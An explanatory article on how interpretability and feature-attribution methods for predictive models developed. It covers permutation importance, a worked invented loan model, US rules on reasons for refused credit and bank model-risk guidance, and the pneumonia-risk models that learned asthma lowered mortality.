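# How feature attribution and other explanation methods for predictive models developed, and what carries over to generative models

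## Predictive models and the need to explain them

A predictive model takes a description of a case and outputs a score or a class, such as a credit score for a loan applicant, a risk of death for a patient, or the label "chair" for a photograph. Each item in the description is a feature, such as the applicant's income or one pixel of the photograph. Most predictive models now come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs fit many past cases with known outcomes. For many kinds of model, nobody can read the resulting rule. Explanation methods work out what determined an output and present it in a form that a person can use. Feature attribution, one of the most widely used, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output.

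People wanted to understand their models before machine learning existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) starts its history of the field with the linear regressions that Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used in the early nineteenth century. A linear regression is a weighted sum of features, and each weight is the effect of its feature, so the model needs no separate explanation. Research on explaining models that people cannot interpret directly began to grow quickly only around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs.

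### How accuracy and readability parted

In the 1980s statisticians developed two kinds of model that are more flexible than a weighted sum but that a person can still follow. One is the decision tree, which is a series of questions. Each question compares one feature with a threshold (is the debt ratio above 0.4?) and sends the case down one of two branches, until the case reaches an end point with a prediction. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) describes the standard method, CART, which dates from 1984. CART finds the feature and threshold that leave the two groups purest, splits there, and repeats this within each group. It measures impurity as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group, so a group whose members all belong to one class has an impurity of zero.

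People outside statistics can read the resulting tree. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001), one of CART's inventors, recalls showing a tree of court delays to Colorado judges. One split identified District N as slow, and on his way out Breiman overheard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

The generalised additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani published in 1986, outputs a sum of curves, one for each feature:

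$$y = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3) + \cdots$$

Each curve in an additive model depends on only one feature, so a reader can examine the curves one at a time. The curves can also bend, whereas a linear model can only fit straight lines. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of criminal reoffending, where predicted risk ought to fall with age and then level off. Doctors could read an additive model of pneumonia risk.

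More accurate models displaced simpler ones in many uses, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from their size. A random forest, introduced by Breiman in 2001, combines the votes of a hundred or so trees, each grown on a random resample of the cases with a random choice of features at every split. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each concentrating on the errors left by the earlier ones. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of intermediate quantities that its designers did not assign meanings to. Anyone can follow a case down one tree, but it is much harder to follow it down a hundred and then account for the vote.

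Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his tests, using a forest instead of a single tree cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising letters and from 17.1 to 6.2 per cent in reading handwritten digits, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on a diabetes data set. He called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, and advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. Most later explanation methods assume this order of work.

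Rudin, who builds readable models herself, thinks the dilemma mostly disappears for one large class of problems, those with noisy outcomes. When cases with the same features can have different outcomes, as with loans and illnesses, no model predicts very well and many models predict about equally well. Breiman had named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories. If the set of near-equal models is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains some simple ones, provided that simple functions can approximate the complex ones closely enough. Photographs and language have less of this noise (a picture of a chair always contains a chair), and she accepts that very complex networks dominate there.

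Breiman's figures only partly fit her account. She would predict the small gain on diabetes and the large gains on letters and digits, but the forest also cut the error on a breast cancer data set from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. Her general answer to such comparisons is that a CART tree is not the best tree available, because CART picks its splits greedily and modern computers can search for better ones.

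Newer comparisons suggest that the accuracy gap between readable models and others is modest on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data, and that additive models remain competitive with the networks, particularly on small tables. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library and its developers' own tests, reports that networks pretrained on tables typically score 2 to 4 percentage points higher than boosted trees. A lender that insists on a readable model may lose a few points of accuracy or none, and can only find out by testing. Readable models are rarely an option for photographs and text.

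### What counts as an explanation

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives a workable test for whether a model is interpretable: a person should be able to take in the whole model at once and work out by hand what it outputs for any particular case. Even types of model that are usually readable can fail this test. Molnar and colleagues point out that a linear regression with hundreds of features or a very deep tree is no longer that interpretable.

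A model that fails the test can still be explained post hoc, that is, after training and without changing the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else a user can learn from the model. One post hoc method is to fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates the complex one, and then interpret the surrogate.

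Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ because a feature that has little effect on average may determine a particular output.

A local attribution needs something to compare the output with. An income of 30,000 does not lower a score in the abstract; it lowers it by comparison with some other income. The input that supplies the comparison is the baseline. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a model $f$ gives the input $x$ the output $f(x)$ and the baseline $x'$ the output $f(x')$, and most additive methods divide up the difference

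$$\Delta f = f(x) - f(x').$$

Many of these methods require the features' shares to sum to $\Delta f$ exactly. The baseline may be all zeros, the average case or a draw from the training data, and the model does not determine which to use. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and want authors to report those assumptions along with the numbers.

People judge explanations by two standards that they easily confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For example, if a lender tells an applicant that frequent job changes led to the refusal, the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model has no feature for job changes. The paper argues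 that where explanations carry legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The person who receives it has no reason to object.

### Permutation importance

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, called a forest impenetrable to simple interpretation and offered a global measure of feature importance as a start. It measures how much worse the forest predicts when one feature's values are randomly shuffled.

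1. Grow each tree on a sample drawn at random, with replacement, from the training cases. About a third of the cases stay out of any one sample, so they can serve as a test of that tree.
2. Among those left-out cases, shuffle the values of one feature and keep everything else in place. Each case now has somebody else's income, say, with its own debts.
3. Run the shuffled cases down the tree and record the class it predicts. When all the trees are done, take the most common prediction for each case and count the errors.
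4. Compare this error rate with the rate for the unshuffled cases. The percentage increase is the importance of the feature. Repeat for every other feature.

The same procedure works on any model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature $j$ as

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right],$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome of case $i$, $L$ measures the size of an error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ with its value of feature $j$ shuffled.

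Breiman tested permutation importance on the voting records of 435 members of Congress, with 16 votes as the features and party as the class to predict. Shuffling the values of one vote tripled the error. A random forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3 per cent, about the same as with all 16, so in this case the measure had correctly identified the most important feature.

Breiman's results were less straightforward on a hepatitis data set, which covers 155 patients, 32 of whom died, and 19 features. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent. Breiman got 17.4 per cent with logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and 12.3 per cent with a forest. Features 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance, but a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated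 and carried nearly the same information. A high importance therefore means that this forest relies on the feature, but another forest might manage without it.

Correlated features cause a worse problem. If a model has features for both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the measure then depends on what the model outputs for patients who do not exist. Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data in which they had set the true weight of each of ten features. When all the features were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three others with the same weight, and frequently above a feature with a larger one. Linear models still ranked the features correctly. The forests and neural networks went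 wrong because they had to extrapolate: they had no training cases near some of the combinations that shuffling created, and their predictions there were erratic. *TRIP* (2025) finds the same inflation in its own simulations and proposes a statistical test to detect it. Shuffling only among cases that are alike in their other features avoids most of the impossible combinations, but, as Molnar and colleagues note, it also changes what the measure means.

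### Who asks for explanations

A global ranking like this mostly helps the developer, who wants to know whether the model has learned something sensible and where the data are wrong. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But she could show the logistic regression to the power company's engineers, and their comments exposed faults in the data and helped her team restate the problem.

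A decision-maker, such as a doctor or a loan officer, must choose whether to follow the model in a single case. Breiman's friends in biostatistics told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression, and he conceded that doctors who had to choose would take interpretability over accuracy. The person affected by the decision wants to know why it went against them, whether the facts behind it were right, and what they could change. Averages over all applicants don't help with any of this. A regulator cares about individual cases, but also about whether the model as a whole treats people lawfully and whether the reasons a firm gives are the ones that determined its decisions.

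Some of these people can catch a bad explanation more easily than others. A developer can check a stated reason by changing an input and running the model again, but a refused applicant has only the refusal letter and cannot run that test.

### A loan model small enough to check

An invented lender makes the difficulty of attribution concrete. Its model has three features (yearly income in thousands, the ratio of debt to income, and the number of late payments) and computes

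$$\text{score} = 500 + 4 \times \text{income} - 200 \times \text{debt ratio} - 30 \times \text{late payments} - 100 \times \text{debt ratio} \times \text{late payments}.$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.5 and 2 late payments scores 500 + 120 − 100 − 60 − 100 = 360, so the lender rejects the application. A reference applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.3 and no late payments scores 500 + 200 − 60 = 640. This model is useful here because an explanation method can treat it as opaque, and a reader can check the method's answer by working through the formula by hand.

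The effect attributed to a feature depends on the baseline. An income of 30 lowers the applicant's score by 80 points if the baseline is the reference applicant, but raises it by 120 if the baseline is all zeros, which scores 500.

The last term is the hardest to explain because it is a product of two features, which makes the effect of debt depend on late payments. A rise of 0.1 in the debt ratio lowers the score by 20 points for someone who has always paid on time and by 40 points for someone with two late payments. No additive model could reproduce this exactly, because its curve for debt would need two slopes at the same debt ratio. Permutation importance does include the product, since, as *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests* explains, it covers a feature's own effect together with its interactions. But shuffling either feature changes the product, so the product counts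 towards the importance of both.

Dividing the 280-point gap between the two applicants among the features runs into the same problem. One can start from the reference applicant and worsen one feature at a time, or start from the refused applicant and improve one feature at a time.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Points lost by worsening this feature alone | Points gained by repairing this feature alone |
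|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Debt ratio | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 120 | 160 |
| Sum | | | 240 | 320 |

Neither column adds up to 280. Income accounts for 80 points in both because it appears in only one term. But 100 × 0.2 × 2 = 40 points arise only when debt and late payments change together. Worsening one feature at a time misses these points, and repairing one at a time counts them twice. Even complete knowledge of the formula doesn't determine how to divide them between debt and late payments. A method that reports three numbers adding up to 280 therefore needs an additional rule for dividing them. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory.

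## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before anyone had a method for explaining a neural network. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to be able to correct a lender who had acted on wrong information.

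### What a lender must tell the applicant

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. A lender that refuses an application has taken "adverse action" and generally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to notify the applicant. This adverse action notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The duty can arise without a formal refusal. In an example from the CFPB, a lender that tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record has denied an application.

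Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented lender in the previous section therefore could not give "you scored 360 and needed 600" as its reason, although that is why its system refused the loan.

Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the lender refused the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a debt. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

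These rules in effect required faithfulness some forty years before researchers in natural language processing defined the term, but the requirement is limited. Under Appendix C of the regulation, which contains sample notices, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The sample form has a checklist of common reasons, and three of them match the features of the invented loan model: insufficient income, excessive obligations in relation to income, and delinquent credit obligations. An applicant who received all three would know which parts of the file mattered, but not how much each mattered or what value would have been good enough.

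A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a score from a credit bureau to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

Lenders could easily meet the duty to give reasons with the models of the time. They had been scoring applicants with scorecards since the late 1950s. A scorecard lists a few features and awards points for each range of values, perhaps 40 for ten years at the same address and 15 for two, and the score is the sum. The points for each feature don't depend on the others, so a clerk could see from the card where the applicant had lost the most points.

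The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to identify where an applicant lost points. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average points for that factor. The average can be taken among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or among all applicants. No method is compulsory, and the lender may use any other that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

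The invented loan model becomes a scorecard once its last term, the product of debt ratio and late payments, is removed:

$$\text{score} = 500 + 4 \times \text{income} - 200 \times \text{debt ratio} - 30 \times \text{late payments}.$$

The refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.5 and 2 late payments, scores 460 on this scorecard. Suppose that applicants who just reached the pass mark of 600 have an average income of 45, a debt ratio of 0.28 and 0.8 late payments, and that all applicants have an average income of 35, a debt ratio of 0.45 and 1 late payment. Comparing the refused applicant with each group gives the following results.

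| Feature | Points below applicants who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 20 |
| Debt ratio | 44 | 10 |
| Late payments | 36 | 30 |
| Sum | 140 | 60 |

Each column adds up exactly, since the applicant's score of 460 is 140 points below the pass mark and 60 below the general average of 520. A lender that gives two reasons would report income and debt from the left-hand column, but late payments and income from the right-hand one, where late payments move from last place to first. Both notices would be accurate, and the commentary permits both. This is the baseline problem again, and American credit law lets the lender choose the baseline.

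The invented averages may exaggerate the difference between the two lists. A lender whose two groups of applicants resemble each other would get much the same list from either comparison. Still, the applicant cannot tell which comparison the lender used.

### When the features interact

Putting the product term back causes a different problem, which remains even when everyone agrees on the baseline. A lender could try to imitate the scorecard by changing one feature at a time, either worsening the reference applicant's features or improving the refused applicant's. On a scorecard, both directions would give the same result because each feature carries a fixed number of points. With the product term, they give the totals of 240 and 320 from the previous section, and neither matches the true gap of 280.

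Even though a lender does not have to print the numbers, their failure to add up can matter because the notice depends on their ranking. Late payments rank first in both directions. Worsening puts income second, at 80 points against 40 for debt, while repairing ties income and debt at 80 each. Suppose the lender breaks the tie in favour of debt and reports late payments and debt. An applicant who then fixes both problems, matching the reference applicant on each, scores 560 and is refused again. Fixing late payments and income instead would have brought the score to exactly 600.

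The applicant in this example has no grounds for complaint under Regulation B. The lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal, but need not give a set of changes that would lead to approval. Researchers call such changes recourse when the person can make them. The rule does not require the lender to check that fixing the listed problems would be enough, although many people would read the list as things to fix, as the Senate committee hoped they would.

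The commentary's wording is also hard to apply to models with interactions. Both of its comparisons assume that the applicant has a score on each factor, but in such a model those scores don't exist until someone defines them. A lender can still use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of the two methods the commentary describes, but it is hard to say what results those two would give. The lender must name real factors, name the principal ones, and be accurate, but it can choose the baseline, the rule for dividing up interactions, and the number of reasons. In a model with three features, these choices affect the second reason on the list. With several hundred features that overlap and interact, they could plausibly affect most of the list.

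### Reasons for neural networks and boosted trees

One response is to restrict the model. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, constrained its NeuroDecision neural network so that improving any input can never lower the score. The reasons come from a calculation the industry calls "points below maximum." It starts with every input at its best-scoring value, replaces one input with the applicant's own value, and records the drop in score. It repeats this for each input, and the inputs with the largest drops become the reasons.

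This is the "worsening" calculation again, with an ideal applicant as the reference. The constraint prevents absurd reasons. Without it, a network might have learned from a quirk in the data that a slightly lower debt ratio is riskier, and the lender would have to give low debt as a reason for refusal. But the constraint does not remove interactions. The invented loan model satisfies it, since more debt and more late payments never raise the score, and the two directions still give different results.

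The same swaps work on boosted trees because swapping needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Many lenders now take their reasons instead from Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could change. Either way, the lender now computes the reasons with a second procedure instead of reading them directly from the model, and somebody has to check that procedure.

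FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre for financial regulation, organised such a check with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University and published the results in 2022. The team trained models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks to predict credit card default from credit bureau records. Seven companies that sell explanation software applied their tools to the models, and the team also ran open-source methods. One task was to identify the main features behind individual refusals. The team tested whether those features drove the model's predictions and whether different tools picked the same ones. Some tools identified important features reliably even in the complex models, but no tool was best at every task.

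That result is encouraging for lenders, but it does not support a simple rule. A regulator could not just approve one method, and lenders cannot assume that a tool that worked well on someone else's model will work on theirs. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) draws roughly this lesson and discusses how lenders can validate a technique in the setting where they use it.

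### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

By 2022 the CFPB was worried that some lenders used the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot do so may not use the algorithm for credit decisions. A footnote added that post hoc explanation methods approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

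Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, addressed the way some lenders used the checklist on the sample form, ticking whichever box came closest. The CFPB said the list was never meant to be complete, and that a lender must state the true reason even if it isn't listed. It also wanted more detail where lenders use unusual data. For example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought and where.

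Neither circular is in force. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons, none specific to algorithms: it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, it needs less guidance because it is cutting back enforcement, and firms had no strong reason to rely on documents that were not binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it planned to continue reviewing the documents.

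The withdrawal may have changed more in practice than in law. Lenders still have to give specific, principal and accurate reasons under the statute, the regulation and the commentary, because guidance only interprets duties that already exist. A lender probably cannot meet the accuracy requirement with reasons it has no way of validating, so the main conclusion of the 2022 circular still seems to hold. But the withdrawal removed the explicit warning about post hoc methods and made the CFPB much less likely to act on it. The CFPB's notice points to the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, the bank supervisors and the states as others that can still act. Refused applicants can also sue.

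Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, makes the same legal point in a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It says that CFPB examiners reported in the winter of 2025 that AI scoring models were producing refusals which the institutions could not explain as the law requires. The group wants Congress to require lenders to show, before deploying a system, that it can generate specific and accurate reasons for each person.

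Three major changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, and none concerns adverse action notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center article for lawyers who represent borrowers. In the largest change, the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using the statistical analyses that detect disparate impact. A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

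The amendment matters here because individual reasons are a poor substitute for those statistics. Better Markets cites the student lender Earnest, which paid $2.5 million in a July 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. Its underwriting model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which worked against graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. One of those graduates could have learned from an accurate notice that their college's default rate counted against them, but could not have seen the pattern across thousands of applicants, because a local explanation covers only one applicant.

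### How bank supervisors treat models

Banks have also had reason to understand their models because a bad model can lose them money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the guidance to banks' growing use of models, driven partly by changes in capital rules. Supervisors expected a bank to have independent experts challenge each important model, including the theory behind it, and to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank would have struggled to defend the theory behind a neural network if its staff could not explain why it scored people as it did.

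SR 11-7 was nominally guidance, but banks had reason to treat it as more than that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed it as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

The agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the idea of independent challenge but is much less demanding. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models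 may be more practical. Explanation methods therefore have a recognised place in validation, but the agencies do not say which methods count or how well they must work.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude from scope generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote keeps other AI models in scope, so a boosted tree or neural network that outputs a default risk is covered, but a language model that reads the application and recommends a refusal is not.

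The OCC's bulletin on the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. In the accompanying news release, the OCC described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk.

Better Markets attacked the exclusion in August. It argued that the agencies had kept oversight of familiar statistical models and dropped it for the least understood ones, citing novelty, complexity and other qualities that SR 11-7 had treated as increasing risk. Its criticism of their reasoning is fair, since novelty alone is an odd reason for less scrutiny. But the lending cases in its submission, Earnest and Upstart, don't illustrate the gap very well. Both companies drew criticism for models that predict how borrowers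 will perform, and a bank using such a model would still come under SR 26-2. For those models, the guidance's scope is less of a weakness than the fact that it cannot be enforced. The American Banker piece argues that the old framework did not suit language models and the OCC was right to remove it, but that the agencies should have replaced it.

The OCC partly did so on November 4, when *Super Intelligence* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order. In its news release, the OCC cited the technology's rapid evolution and spread into new uses as background, although novelty had been the reason for leaving these systems out in April.

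The OCC's framework creates no new duties. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes the approach as technology-neutral supervision. Examiners are to assess the risks of each use under existing categories, such as credit risk and compliance risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category. Better Markets had complained that banks had to govern these systems without a formal rulebook. Technically they still do, although their examiners can now consult the framework.

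Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's illustrative scheme sorts uses into four tiers by the consequences of failure, with real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. One of the factors is explainability, which the OCC ties to whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for obligations such as adverse action notices. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC acknowledges that the opacity of these systems can make an outcome harder to explain, but reminds banks that their legal obligations stay the same. A bank that lets a language model refuse a loan owes the applicant the same specific and accurate reasons as a bank that uses a paper scorecard, and has to work out for itself how to identify them.

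## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

A lender that uses a readable model does not have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards. In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh also chose a model they could read, giving up their most accurate one. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs far less, and it can also be safer for low-risk patients because hospitals expose them to other infections.

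### Eight models and the asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features, such as age, temperature, blood results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

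To test the models in their intended use, the team used each one to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. When any of the models was used to select about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died. For selections of between 10 and 60 per cent, the error rates of all eight models were within 1 percentage point of each other. The neural network used about 600 weights, while one of the logistic regressions used nine features and ten numbers. The team remarked that it is difficult to inspect what a trained network has learned, or to correct it with medical knowledge that the data lack.

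Another of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples: a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. The method penalized calling a dying patient "low risk" much more heavily than the reverse. With the penalty set 30 times higher, the rules put 35 per cent of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 1 per cent of that group died, about the rate the clinicians were aiming for.

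The rule learner also found that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Neither of these papers includes the rule. It comes from a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, whose lead author had worked on the original study. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The records show the asthma and the survival, so a model fitted to them predicts lower risk for patients with asthma. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

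Cooper and colleagues had data only on patients in hospital, so they had to assume, as they acknowledged, that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails here. Sending patients home at random would provide the ideal data, but they rightly called this unethical.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature or without the asthmatic patients. But they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct that by changing the sign of one weight.

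The accuracy they gave up is easy to overstate. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the data described above, and by 0.86 to 0.77 on a second data set. The second comparison comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients and predicted deaths, severe complications and some intensive-care admissions. Logistic regression did oddly badly there, scoring 0.774 when fitted to all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 when fitted to half of them. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

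Small gains can still be worth having. In the same study, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had sent home 280, and each group included five patients with a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that using the network nationally could save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of those 394 patients had been treated in hospital, so the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The asthma rule gives reason to doubt that assumption.

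### An additive model with pairwise terms

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. They started from the generalised additive model, the sum of curves described in the first section, and added terms for selected pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts a probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that contributions can be added while the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the average level of risk, each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a coloured grid.

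This form can reproduce the invented loan model exactly, which a plain additive model cannot. The product of debt ratio and late payments becomes a separate pairwise term, so a reader does not have to divide its points between the two features.

The fitting goes in stages:

1. Fit the curves without any pairs. The classic procedure, which Bau traces to work by Breiman and Jerome Friedman in 1985, starts with rough curves and repeatedly adjusts each one to the error that remains. Caruana and colleagues instead build each curve from many shallow decision trees that use only that feature. They repeat the fit on 100 random resamples and average the results, and the variation between resamples gives each curve an error band.
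2. Take the errors that the curves leave and rank every possible pair of features by how much of that error it could explain. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs.
3. Add the highest-ranked pairs, and choose their number by testing on held-out parts of the training data. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs, which gave it 56 terms in all.
4. Shift each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, and put the overall average into $\beta_0$. A doctor can then delete a term without raising or lowering risk across the board.

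Ordinary boosted trees mix many features in each tree, which is largely why nobody can read the result. Here each tree uses only one feature or one pair of features, so the whole model can be shown in 56 graphs, however many trees it has.

The team also fitted the model to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The training set had 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The AUCs on the test patients were as follows.

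| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models scored highest on pneumonia and about the same as boosted trees on readmission. The comparison does not include a neural network, but according to the abstract of a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the curves. The logistic regression used ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the pairwise model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

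The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, more than any doctor will study. But for an individual patient, each term contributes one number, and the software can list the largest. One patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. The listed numbers are the ones the model added up, so this local explanation needs no second procedure. It is still partial, because the six largest terms leave out thousands of others.

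### Reading and editing a curve

The curve for age in the pneumonia model, measured in log odds, is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then steeply, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. Suppose the average risk is 10 per cent, which is −2.2 in log odds, and a patient's other terms sum to zero. At 40 the total is −2.47, a risk of about 8 per cent, and at 86 it is −1.85, or about 14 per cent.

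The curve also has small jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, and the change in insurance that came with it, might explain the first. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. They expect boosted trees to contain similar jumps that nobody notices.

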